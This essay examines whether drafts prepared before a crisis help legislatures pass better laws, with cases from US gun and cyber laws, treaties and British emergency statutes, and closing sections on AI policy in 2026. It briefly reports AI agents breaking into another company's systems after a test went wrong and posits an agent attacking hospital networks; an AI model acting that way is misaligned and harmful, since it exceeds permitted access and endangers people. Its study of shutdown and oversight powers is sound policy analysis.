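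On 24 May 2022, an 18-year-old killed nineteen children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, ten days after a mass shooting at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. President Joe Biden signed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act 32 days after the Uvalde shooting. The Congressional Research Service's *Gun Control* (2024) shows that the act includes a Stop Illegal Trafficking in Firearms Act, which shares its title with Leahy's failed amendment and creates offences for the same two practices. The 2022 law also gave young buyers an added check of their juvenile records, lasting up to ten days. This was more relevant to the crisis, since both gunmen were 18. The law did not extend background checks to all private sales, but it clarified which sellers count as dealers and must therefore run checks.

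The negotiators succeeded partly by giving up the larger proposals. *Leaving Wish Lists at the Door Senators Found Consensus on Guns* (Karni and Cochrane, 2022) reports that Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut opened the talks with a "blacklist" of ideas to leave out. The House had passed a more ambitious package, but it had no chance in the Senate (The Washington Times, 2022).

The bigger change was among Republicans. Their Senate leader, Mitch McConnell, chose John Cornyn of Texas as the party's negotiator. In 2013, Cornyn and every other Republican on the committee had opposed Schumer's bill. This time he brought along fourteen other Republicans, five more than the bill needed, according to The Texas Tribune's *This was fundamentally important* (2022).

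Public attention also lasted longer than usual. Good Authority's *How did a bipartisan group of senators agree on new gun measures* points out that reporters stayed on the story because the police had waited so long to confront the gunman. By mid-June, 48 per cent of the public called gun control a top priority for Congress, nearly as many as the 51 per cent who named the economy (The Conversation's *Gun reform finally passed Congress after almost three decades of failure*). This attention probably helped Cornyn, but public support had been broad in 2013 too.

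Senators also saved time by putting the gun deal into a bill to name a courthouse in Florida. Both chambers had already passed versions of that bill, so the Senate could amend it and send it back to the House, which agreed the next day. The old trafficking text probably saved some drafting as well, but it had been available for nine years and passed only when Republican leaders wanted a deal.

### Cybersecurity before and after SolarWinds

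In 2018 Congress set up the Cyberspace Solarium Commission to recommend how the United States should defend itself against cyberattacks. Four of its members were sitting legislators. The commission reported in March 2020 and then published draft legislation for many of its proposals. Congress put about two dozen of them into that year's defence bill, including one to create a national cyber director in the White House. Both chambers had passed the final text by 11 December, two days before the public learned that hackers had entered government networks through software made by SolarWinds.

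A crisis therefore cannot explain why Congress created the national cyber director. The commission had sponsors in Congress who could add its proposal to the defence bill that passes every year, and few people outside the White House strongly objected.

The commission had also proposed making companies report serious cyberattacks to the government. The SolarWinds hack greatly strengthened the case for this, because the government learned of it from a security firm that had no general legal duty to report it. Congress still took another fifteen months to pass the proposal. Companies objected to short deadlines and penalties, and legislators disagreed about which attacks the law should cover. Negotiators left the proposal out of the defence bill in December 2021, even though a ransomware attack had shut down a major fuel pipeline that May.

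Congress finally passed the reporting law in March 2022 as part of a large spending bill, less than three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. The law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report a serious attack within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. The invasion may have sped up the vote, but by then the sponsors had mostly settled their differences. The same commission produced both proposals, and the one with less opposition passed first, without a crisis.

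### Treaties with and without a shock

The Option Space, a newsletter on AI policy, contrasts two nuclear accidents in its study of when alarming events led to international agreements. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 led to major changes in American regulation but no treaty, since it did no harm abroad. Chernobyl spread radioactive fallout across Europe in April 1986, and within five months governments had agreed on two binding conventions, one on warning other countries of an accident and one on helping countries respond. The International Atomic Energy Agency could convene both sides of the Cold War because the Soviet Union was already a member. It had also published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, which the negotiators could build on.

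The newsletter's other main cases are the ozone layer and COVID-19. It concludes that treaties are more likely when there is an existing institution, a clear cause, harm across borders, aligned political interests and an available solution. Chatham House, a London think tank, identifies similar conditions by comparing the 2008 financial crisis, the pandemic and WannaCry, a ransomware attack that infected more than 200,000 computers in a day in May 2017. WannaCry cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million and led the government to centralise its response to cyberattacks. But it produced little international regulation, which Chatham House attributes to the lack of a body with authority to act.

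Both lists are plausible, but they rest on very few cases. With five conditions and four main cases, many other explanations would fit equally well. Whether each condition held was also judged after the outcome was known, and sources can judge the same institution differently. The Option Space treats the World Health Organization as an existing institution that was not enough to secure cooperation over COVID-19, while Chatham House treats it as too weak to count as a foundation. The Option Space acknowledges this problem and calls its conditions a rough map, not a predictive model.

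It is also unclear how much the ozone hole contributed to the Montreal Protocol. Scientists first warned in 1974 that chemicals called CFCs could destroy ozone, and governments signed the protocol in 1987, two years after the discovery of a hole over Antarctica. But scientists did not confirm what had caused the hole until just after the signing. Industry's change of position may have mattered more. DuPont, a major CFC producer, had opposed regulation but came to support it once it expected to profit from substitutes.

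Some of those substitutes, called HFCs, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. In 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius proposed amending the protocol to phase them down, and the United States, Canada and Mexico soon offered a similar text. Governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in October 2016 without a sudden disaster to prompt them. They spent most of the seven years negotiating who would cut first and who would pay. India and the Gulf states, for example, won a later start than China. The early proposals were useful because they gave the parties something specific to bargain over, within an institution that had already phased out similar chemicals.

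### What seems to matter besides a ready text

Of the obstacles to passing a proposal, the evidence is strongest for an organised opponent with enough allies to block a vote. Such opposition helps explain the 2013 gun vote, the long delay in oil spill legislation and the slow progress of cyberattack reporting laws. The ozone treaty became easier to reach when a leading opponent changed sides. But organised opponents can still lose, as Australia's gun owners did in 1996.

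A sponsor in power also seems important, but not enough on its own. In 2013 the president and the Senate majority leader both wanted background checks, but they lacked a sponsor who could deliver votes from the other party, as Cornyn did in 2022. The evidence is good but partly circular, because nearly every law has a powerful sponsor by the time it passes.

The cases of the national cyber director and the Kigali Amendment suggest that agreement on the remedy can sometimes replace a crisis. But a majority may agree on a measure and still fail to pass it, as happened with straw purchases in 2013. It is also easy to assume, after a law has passed, that people already agreed on it. Earlier votes and public statements are better evidence of agreement than the law's passage.

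There is weaker evidence that clear attribution of the harm helps a proposal pass, at least within one country. Everyone knew who had carried out the Sandy Hook shooting, and few people dispute that an earthquake caused the damage. Whether the proposal would have prevented the harm seems to matter more. Attribution probably matters more between countries than within one, because governments can blame each other, as China and the United States did over the origin of COVID-19.

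### Showing that a draft caused a law

Matching text or a witness's account can show that drafters used an old proposal, but not that the law would have been slower or different without it. To show that the proposal made a difference, researchers would need to start with the proposals instead of the laws. They could use the dated records of Congress to list every bill introduced on a subject before a crisis, then count how many passed afterward and how many failed.

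Better still, they could compare places that suffered the same shock at the same time, such as American states or the countries hit by COVID-19. If those with a finished draft passed laws sooner, or passed laws with more of the draft's unusual provisions, that would be fairly strong evidence. Governments that prepare drafts are probably better run in other ways, and the comparison would have to allow for that. Drafts written by chance or for unrelated reasons would help, because having one would be little indication of how capable a government was.

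## Whether laws passed in haste are worse laws

Having a draft ready lets a legislature act sooner, but this is useful only if the resulting law is about as good as a slower one would have been. Many lawyers doubt that it will be. The Law Society told the House of Lords Constitution Committee in 2009 that rushed legislation is "invariably bad", but its witness could name only one fast-tracked law that had proved redundant or unworkable, the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991.

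Critics of hasty laws tend to treat four complaints as one: the drafting contains mistakes, the remedy does not fit the problem, the powers are wider than the emergency needs, and the powers never go away. A law can have one of these faults without the others, so each complaint needs its own evidence.

### What would count as evidence

A drafting error is a mismatch between a law's text and what its authors meant. Early corrections and court cases over unintended meanings would be evidence that haste causes drafting errors only if they were more common for hasty laws than for ordinary ones. Laws passed slowly also contain errors. For example, Parliament debated the Local Government Finance Act 1988 for months, yet the act accidentally made owners of holiday caravans pay a new local tax. A fast-tracked bill, listed by the House of Lords Constitution Committee, fixed this.

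A remedy fits badly if the law works as written but does little about the problem, which can be judged by whether anyone used the law and whether the harm fell. The terrorism law passed after the 1998 Omagh bombing was meant to help courts convict people of belonging to a banned group based on a senior police officer's opinion. A decade later, the chief prosecutor for England and Wales knew of no prosecution there that had used the Act. In Northern Ireland, the police had never been willing to disclose the intelligence behind an officer's opinion.

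Powers are probably too wide if officials use them for something unlike the original emergency. In October 2008 the British government froze the assets of Landsbanki, a failing Icelandic bank, under the Anti-Terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001. After the September 11 attacks, Parliament had passed that Act in a month. The text covered threats to the economy, so its use against Landsbanki did not depend on a drafting error, but few MPs in 2001 can have been thinking of a bank failure.

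It is easy to document that a power became permanent but harder to interpret why, since a power may survive simply because it is useful. To count permanence against a law, critics need to show that the power outlasted the need for it, or that legislators kept it without seriously asking whether it was still needed.

### The Dangerous Dogs Act

In the spring of 1991, dogs badly injured several people in Britain, including young children. Kenneth Baker, the home secretary, responded with a bill against pit bull terriers and three other types of fighting dog. Under the bill, courts would have to order the destruction of any illegally kept dog. The Home Office had consulted on dog control the year before, but by Baker's account the government designed the bill only after the attacks.

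The Commons took every stage of the bill in one sitting in June. The timetable ended the opening debate at 10 p.m., allowed amendments until 3 a.m. and set 4 a.m. as the limit for all stages. Ministers called this the "equivalent of two full days". The Lords then spent the normal amount of time on the bill, which passed shortly before the summer recess.

The Act's drafting soon led to disputes. It banned dogs of the "type" known as the pit bull terrier, and an accused owner had to prove that a dog was not of that type. In 1993 the High Court ruled that "type" was a wider term than "breed", which left owners and experts to argue over individual animals. These arguments started long before Parliament amended the Act in 1997 to let courts spare a dog's life, though Baker blames them on that change.

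The remedy also fit the problem poorly. Dogs of many kinds bite people, so a ban on four types could not have prevented most attacks. In 2018 a Commons committee concluded that the ban had not worked, and noted that hospital admissions for dog attacks had risen by about 80 per cent since 2005. That increase does not prove that the ban was useless, since admissions might have risen more without it. Automatic destruction went further than safety required, because it applied to dogs that had never hurt anyone.

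The Act had no expiry date. In 2023, after another series of attacks, ministers used it to ban a further type, the XL bully.

More time in the Commons might not have prevented much of this, since the Lords had time to find better wording and did not. Banning dogs by type was the main mistake, and a slower Parliament could have made it too. Baker argued that waiting for the next session would have delayed the law by almost a year, during which a dog might have killed a child. That is a good reason to pass a bill before the summer, but not to rush it through the Commons in one night.

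### Higgs and Romano on laws that stay

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs made the best-known argument that some emergency powers become permanent. He argued that the American government takes on new powers during a war or depression and afterward gives up only some of them, because agencies and beneficiaries defend what they have gained and the public has become used to a larger state. The Mercatus Center's *A Dozen Dangerous Presumptions of Crisis Policymaking* calls this a "ratchet effect". The usual example is withholding income tax from wages, which Congress introduced in 1943 to help pay for the war and never ended.

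Higgs's argument is about crises more than speed, since a wartime law that took a year to pass could last just as long. Crisis measures also don't always become permanent. Congress let the emergency currency law of 1908 expire, and price controls ended soon after the Second World War.

Romano criticized the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and later extended that criticism to financial laws in general. In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, Romano argues that Congress legislates after a crisis before anyone understands what happened, and so adopts "off-the-rack solutions" that often suit the problem poorly. These mistakes are then hard to correct, because in the American system repealing a law is at least as difficult as passing one.

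Romano proposes that such laws expire unless Congress renews them after a formal review. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation* (2013) explains that the review would happen once people were calmer and better information was available. Supporters would then need the votes to keep a rule, which now stays in force unless its opponents have the votes to repeal it.

### The defence of acting quickly

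John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, thinks this would help financial firms, which already have the advantage over investors (*The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, 2012). Investors are numerous and poorly organised, while financial firms are few, rich and well organised, so in normal times the firms usually win. A crisis lets a political entrepreneur organise the investors and pass a reform, but public interest then fades. Regulators apply the law with less conviction, enforcement weakens and legislators start to remove parts of it. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve". He accepts that reform laws often contain flaws, but says these are usually removed quickly as the law is weakened.

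If Coffee is right, the industry would know from an expiry date how long it had to wait. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American banking law after the financial crisis, offers some support. Coffee (2018) reports that almost every change in American financial regulation since 2012 had loosened it. One rollback affected the stress tests, which check whether a bank could survive a severe downturn. Coffee thought these tests might be the Act's most useful part. Silicon Valley Bank, which had benefited from the looser rules, failed in March 2023. In its own review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, but also the weaker rules and supervision.

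Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, also law professors, defend haste for a different reason. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argue that legislators and judges should usually defer to the executive in an emergency, when delay is harmful and the executive knows more and can act faster. They do not think fear necessarily makes decisions worse, since it can also overcome complacency. They also doubt that emergencies permanently expand government power, because American governments restricted civil liberties in several wars and largely restored them afterward. In *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009), they add that Congress cannot write detailed rules in time, so it has little choice but to give the executive broad authority.

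The 2008 bank rescue supports that last point, because the Act's broad wording let the Treasury change its plan within days. But Posner and Vermeule's argument covers only what is urgent, so it doesn't justify leaving out an end date or adding a clause that officials have wanted for years. Legislators who defer to the executive also cannot easily tell when it is exaggerating.

### Measuring speed and quality

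Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, examined 25 important banking laws that Congress passed between 1927 and 2010. Ten were crisis laws, meaning that Congress passed them during a banking crisis or within two years of its end. The crisis laws contained an average of 1,220 words that impose duties or bans, such as "shall" and "prohibited", compared with 339 in the other laws. They also had almost three times as many conditional terms, such as "if" and "unless", which Romano treats as a sign of complexity. Both differences were statistically significant.

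These counts measure how much Congress regulated, and Romano accepts that more regulation is not necessarily bad policy. The counts also do not measure haste. Congress passed Dodd-Frank 22 months after Lehman Brothers failed, and the law, at more than 800 pages, probably raises the average for crisis laws considerably.

Romano also uses word counts to challenge Coffee's cycle. Restrictive wording in federal banking regulations grew from 1915 to 2015 with only brief dips. After the largest dip, in the late 1990s, the total passed its earlier peak within three years of the low point. This is good evidence that the rules do not shrink for long, but weaker evidence about enforcement, since regulators can keep a rule and stop applying it firmly.

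Brenner and Fazekas (2021), in *Can impact assessments tame legislative drift?*, come closer to testing the effect of speed. They followed more than 2,500 laws passed in France, Hungary, Italy and the United Kingdom between 2006 and 2012 and recorded when each parliament first amended them. After controlling for a law's length, the economy and changes of government, they found that laws that spent longer in parliament were not amended less. If anything, they were amended slightly more, perhaps because controversial bills take longer.

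The rate of first amendment was 32 to 42 per cent lower for laws whose likely effects officials had studied in an impact assessment. But governments did not choose at random which bills to assess, so the assessments may not have caused the difference. Hungarian figures for 1990–2014 also do not support the idea that laws passed more slowly are better. Among 738 laws that parliament amended within the same term, the time a bill had taken to pass had no significant relationship with the number of changes.

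Amendments are a crude measure of a law's quality, because critics of a bad law may lack the votes to amend it, and a good law may need amending when circumstances change. *Signaling Incentives and Quality of Legislation* uses other measures, including readability and how often later legal acts cite a law, but a law might also be cited often because it is notorious.

These averages are also of little use for judging laws passed extremely fast. Feldman and Brandstater (2023) report that the Canadian Parliament passed some COVID-19 bills in a day, whereas the average government bill just before the pandemic had taken more than 250 days. A study of ordinary bills may miss problems that arise when members have only hours to read one. The Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, blamed reduced scrutiny for laws that ministers had to amend or abandon, according to PoliticsHome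 (2024). Such examples suggest that haste makes laws worse, but carefully scrutinised laws also fail.

The evidence does not support the claim that laws passed faster are generally worse, but it is too indirect to show that haste is harmless. Individual cases support the complaints about breadth and permanence better than the statistics do.

### Expiry dates and reviews

The Lords committee recommended that fast-tracked laws should normally have a sunset clause. Britain's experience with such clauses is mixed. The terrorism powers of 1974 were due to lapse after six months, but Parliament renewed them in one form or another year after year. Baker valued the annual debates because they let Parliament comment on the terrorist threat. Brice Dickson, the Belfast law professor, thought the debates only looked effective. They were short, MPs received little evidence on how the police had used the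 powers, and the official reviewers did not ask whether ordinary law would be enough. Congress likewise kept most of the expiring powers in the USA PATRIOT Act, making them permanent in 2006.

A sunset clause worked better after the bank Northern Rock ran into trouble. In February 2008 Parliament took three days to pass a law that let the government take over failing banks. The law was due to expire a year later, so the government had to introduce a full replacement before then, and the Lords spent almost three months on it. MPs could amend the replacement, whereas a renewal vote would only have let them accept or reject the old text. The Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, recommended that governments use an ordinary bill for every renewal.

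An expiry date can also cause more haste. The 2001 terrorism Act gave the government a temporary power to detain foreign suspects without trial. Britain's highest court ruled against the power in December 2004, and ministers then pushed a replacement through Parliament in 17 days to have it in place before the power expired. The Commons and the Lords sat for 36 hours to settle their final disagreements.

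An expiry date limits a power least when the person who holds the power can also renew it. In the United States, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and every president since Jimmy Carter has renewed the one that Carter declared over Iran in 1979.

The committee also wanted each fast-tracked law reviewed within one year, or two at most. That timing is sensible, since Brenner and Fazekas found that the risk of a first amendment is highest in the first 20 to 30 months. But ministers can ignore a review. In 2003 a committee of senior politicians told the government that it urgently needed to replace detention without trial, but the government kept the power until a court ruled against it a year later.

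Ministers can also neglect to justify their haste. The notes to a later fast-tracked bill listed 14 questions based on the committee's work. Laing, a Conservative member of the committee, complained to the Lords that the government had not answered all of them.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman of Yale Law School proposed a stricter form of expiry in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). After an attack, the executive could use emergency powers alone for a week or two. A simple majority of legislators could then extend them for about two months. The next extension would need 60 per cent, the one after that 70 per cent, and every later one 80 per cent. Legislators could therefore extend the powers easily while the danger was fresh, but within a year a fairly small minority could block their renewal. That prospect would give the executive a reason to use the powers carefully.

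The rule's 80 per cent threshold would have ended Britain's terrorism powers while the IRA was still bombing English towns, because Labour voted against renewing them through much of the 1980s. Whether that would have been an improvement depends on whether ordinary criminal law was good enough, the question Dickson said the reviewers had avoided.

Governments can also get around such a rule. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, requiring a 60 per cent vote for every extension of a state of emergency after the first. But during COVID-19 the government declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, and a minister extended it month by month for two years. British ministers likewise used other laws instead of the Civil Contingencies Act, which had stricter safeguards.

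Transparency International New Zealand's *Faster is not better* reports a proposal by the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties to put the hurdle at the start. Parliament would need a 70 per cent majority to use "urgency", a procedure that can remove the chance for public comment. This might stop governments from rushing routine bills. But after a disaster most members would probably vote for urgency anyway, so Ackerman's later hurdles look more useful against powers that last too long.

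### Does preparation make a hasty law better?

Preparation probably does reduce drafting errors. Britain's improvised emergency law of 1914 needed far more correction than the prepared one of 1939. Laws are also amended less often after impact assessments, which is consistent with this because an assessment makes officials think through a bill's effects beforehand. Neither comparison is conclusive, but both make sense, because drafters should find more mistakes when they have months to check a clause instead of one night.

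There is less reason to expect a prepared law to fit the problem better than one written in haste. Its drafters have to guess what the crisis will be. Britain's influenza bill, for example, contained no lockdown powers.

The claim that preparation lets unwelcome measures into law has more direct support, because officials admit it. Sir John Chilcot, a retired senior civil servant, told the Lords committee that when an emergency bill is moving fast, the temptation to add "one or two things from the back pocket" is nearly irresistible. He called some of the older proposals added to the 1998 terrorism law "iffy" and said they passed without proper justification. The 2001 Act similarly included rules on sharing information for ordinary criminal investigations.

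Some such additions come from legislators rather than officials, and not all are bad. In 2019 MPs used a fast-tracked bill on Northern Ireland's government to provide for same-sex marriage and access to abortion there, which opponents in the Northern Ireland Assembly had blocked. Scottish Legal News' *Lords committee regrets 'constitutionally unacceptable' fast-tracking of Northern Ireland legislation* reports that the House of Lords committee objected to the routine use of fast-track procedure for the region. Many people who agreed with that objection still welcomed the changes to marriage and abortion law.

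Clive Walker, the law professor who described the Home Office's 1973 plans, objected that officials had kept them secret until Parliament was least able to examine them, not that they had planned ahead. He suggested that Parliament demand such drafts well before a crisis. Publication would let critics find errors and excessive powers while there was time to correct them. It would also give opponents time to organise, which is presumably one reason governments prefer to keep the drafts secret.

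## Preparing laws for an AI crisis

In AI policy, a "warning shot" is an AI incident that is serious enough to change policy but not catastrophic. It need not injure anyone. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a cybersecurity model so capable that companies with early access warned it could undermine the security of critical American infrastructure. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) treats this as a warning shot and urges the government to prepare for harder cases.

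More incidents followed that summer, and members of Congress already had relevant bills written or nearly written. None had become law by early December.

### The case for preparing now

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a Chatham House report, argues that a crisis may finally make global AI rules politically possible. It recommends drafting treaties and agreements beforehand so that governments do not have to negotiate from scratch. Each draft would have a fixed core that sets out its scope, main obligations, key terms and general approach to compliance. Governments could then choose modules that suited the crisis and rely on existing bodies for enforcement.

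Each government would also have domestic emergency powers that took effect automatically under conditions set in advance. Officials could demand data from companies or temporarily restrict a system, but courts would set limits and officials would have to be open about what they did.

Under this plan, negotiators could leave the hardest questions, such as who bears the costs and how much sovereignty to give up, until governments are asked to approve the text. That would make drafting easier but may only postpone the dispute over them. The report's example of a ready text, the Kigali Amendment, took seven years to negotiate after the first proposals.

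For American advocates, drafting a bill may be easier than earning the trust of the congressional staff who shape legislation. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, gabsherm argues that good proposals already exist and that safety advocates mainly lack this trust. The essay suggests building relationships with staff years ahead and circulating proposals short enough to anchor a negotiation. This advice is sensible, but the essay overstates the history behind it. The Treasury drafted its three-page bank rescue proposal only after Lehman Brothers failed, not months before the 2008 crisis as the essay claims.

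Some advocates also want every AI policy organisation to keep a detailed checklist for the one to three crises it considers most likely, and to update it twice a year. They accept that the guesses will probably be wrong, but expect officials to have no time to think once a crisis starts.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that without prepared options, officials might crack down far too hard or find that they have no useful tools. Mythos was a fairly easy case because companies could use a private version to find and fix flaws in their software within weeks. Vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take much longer, and nobody can recall an open model once it has been released for anyone to download. Their argument supports spending on testing and defences at least as much as it supports drafting laws.

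### The order that switched off two models

The most drastic American response of 2026 relied on export control rules that had been written for other purposes. In early June, President Donald Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary process for companies to share new models with the government before release. On 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter under the export control rules. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models.

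Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably screen users by nationality, according to *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026). Officials also stopped OpenAI from releasing its latest model to the public. They lifted the restrictions on both companies at the end of June.

The export rules were already in place and worked very quickly, but the legal basis for using them was weak. It is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when someone abroad sends a prompt and receives a reply, according to a Harvard Law Review blog essay. Roosevelt also stretched an old law when he closed the banks in 1933, but Congress confirmed his power within days. Congress passed no such law after the June letter, so another such letter would raise the same doubts.

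The process also allowed little outside review. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not required to. The government kept the letter secret until Bloomberg published it four days later. Leicht and Phillips-Robins add that the order responded to a vulnerability that Anthropic said was common in openly available models. The government may have had better reasons than it gave, but outsiders had little chance to judge them.

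### Ready bills and a stalled Congress

In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after a test went wrong. On 23 July, within days of OpenAI disclosing the break-in, House members introduced two bills. One was the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), sponsored by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would let the government order a company to shut down a dangerous system. The bill's text is stamped 13 July, about a week before the disclosure.

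The other bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require transparency and independent assessments from the largest AI developers. Its main provisions came from a 269-page discussion draft that its sponsors had released seven weeks earlier, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk partly as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This definition matches one in a 2025 California law almost word for word.

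Having these texts let the sponsors introduce bills quickly, but the bills did not get a vote. In August, Lieu said that continuing hacks by AI agents made it urgent to pass the Kill Switch Act that year. Late that month, PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* listed the bill as still in committee.

The Senate's main talks began after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that the race to build self-improving models might lead to human extinction. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports that his resignation and warning largely motivated Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune to negotiate a bipartisan bill.

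Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The talks had stalled by 29 September. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz said that the two parties had not agreed on the bill and that the committee could not take it up before the November election.

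The White House announced an executive order and an accord with AI companies on the same day. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice-president praised the policy of working with the companies instead of regulating them. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, and that they set January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. A company that missed these deadlines would probably face political pressure more than legal penalties.

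California did pass new laws in September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills. One provides for independent organisations to assess frontier models, the most advanced AI models, and has a deadline of January 2028. The other creates a register of AI auditors and has a deadline of January 2029. Legislators had introduced both bills in 2025, so the summer's incidents may have helped them pass but did not inspire them. Neither includes the shutdown requirement from SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

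Outside auditing appeared in California's laws, the White House accord and several federal bills within a few months. That looks like Kingdon's "softening up", but it does not show that any drafter copied a particular text.

### What governments could use in December 2026

The table sorts the main texts by how much work remains before officials could act on them.

| Text | Form | Status | How soon it could be used |
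|---|---|---|---|
| US export control rules | Standing instrument | In force | At once, on doubtful legal grounds |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Standing instrument | In force | Within days, in a severe emergency |
| EU AI Act's powers over general-purpose models | Standing instrument | In force | Probably within weeks |
| California's incident-reporting law | Standing instrument | In force | Within days, for information only |
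| AI Kill Switch Act | Finished draft | Introduced, not passed | After enactment |
| FRONTIER Act and MONITOR Act | Finished drafts | Not passed | After enactment and the creation of a regulator |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Not yet introduced | Emergency orders soon after enactment, most other measures 18 months later |
| China's national emergency plan | Plan | Revised in 2025 | As a general framework |

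The European Union has the clearest standing power over AI models. Its AI Act lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. Providers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents without undue delay. The Commission can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before acting, which is fairer than a sudden order but would take time in a fast-moving emergency.

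American state laws mostly require developers to provide information. California's 2025 law gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours. But California counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an agent broke into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did, its developer might not have to report it on that ground. The law also gives California no power to suspend a model.

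Britain could use the Civil Contingencies Act, which covers serious threats to human welfare, including disruption of communications, but ministers have been reluctant to use it, including in 2020. China's national emergency plan lists AI security alongside older dangers but gives little detail about it.

In September 2026 the United States also announced a channel for communicating with China about AI incidents. Chatham House favours such channels and compares them to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Governments can use them to warn each other, but one government would still have to persuade the other to act.

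AI bills in Congress became stronger towards the end of the year. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.

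The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. But the June discussion draft behind the original FRONTIER Act would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to ArcaMax. The House made a similar reversal on state law before it passed its oil spill bill in 1989. All the pending bills lapse in early January.

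The government also has a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. The White House described it to a few technology companies in August but had not published it by September, when more than two dozen advocates asked for its release. Like the presidential emergency documents, it may be ready for use, but outsiders cannot check how well it would work.

### A power to suspend a model, in three forms

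Suppose an AI agent used by thousands of companies starts breaking into hospital networks. Its developer hesitates to shut it down because many customers depend on it, but the government wants to suspend it.

The Kill Switch Act is a finished draft of a law granting the necessary power. The secretary of homeland security would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, determine that a "covered incident" had occurred, and order the company to take proportionate action. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

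Officials cannot use any of this unless the bill becomes law. Congress could pass it in a day if enough members were frightened, but they might also add unrelated clauses or remove the appeals. The bill has no sunset clause and no time limit on orders, and legislators in a hurry might not notice.

The draft bill may also fail to cover the crisis that occurs. It applies only to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means a controlled attempt to find a system's flaws. The Hugging Face attack began with a test, so a lawyer could argue that the bill would not have applied. The government could reply that the test stopped being controlled once the agents reached another company's computers. The bill also covers only companies that offer the technology to third parties and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so a model that a company used only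 internally would probably not be covered. Britain's influenza bill had a similar gap, because it lacked lockdown powers.

If Congress passed the bill before the hospital attacks, the secretary would have a standing power and could use it within hours of them. The main danger would then be misuse of that power. Leicht and Phillips-Robins cite reports of personality clashes between Anthropic and the government, and suspect that good relations with officials mattered as much as safety in this year's decisions. The bill's consultation, report to Congress and court review are better safeguards than Anthropic had in June. But the report has no deadline, and a court might take weeks to rule while customers went without the system.

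A shutdown could also do harm if hospitals relied on the same agent. The secretary would have to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but the emergency clause mentions only proportionate action. Requiring the secretary to check for such disruption before each order would be a simple improvement.

In the third form, a commission would only recommend that the government be able to suspend a dangerous model. Members of both parties could endorse that recommendation, and it would not go out of date as quickly as a definition based on revenue or computing power. But drafters would still have to decide what counts as an incident, who may appeal and when a suspension ends. Mac Thornberry took about seven weeks to turn the homeland security commission's plan into a bill in 2001. Drafters working during an attack on hospitals would have far less time and be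 more likely to make mistakes.

### Objections to preparing early

Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that policymakers are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long. Like Romano, they expect a bad law to be hard to remove, and their reason is that companies reorganise around it. Their example is rules that apply above a set amount of computing power, which soon cover many more models than legislators intended.

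The Kill Switch Act could have the opposite problem and cover too few systems. It applies to systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current prices. As computing gets cheaper, an equally powerful system could fall below the threshold. The bill would let the government update its definitions every year, but officials would have to keep up with falling prices.

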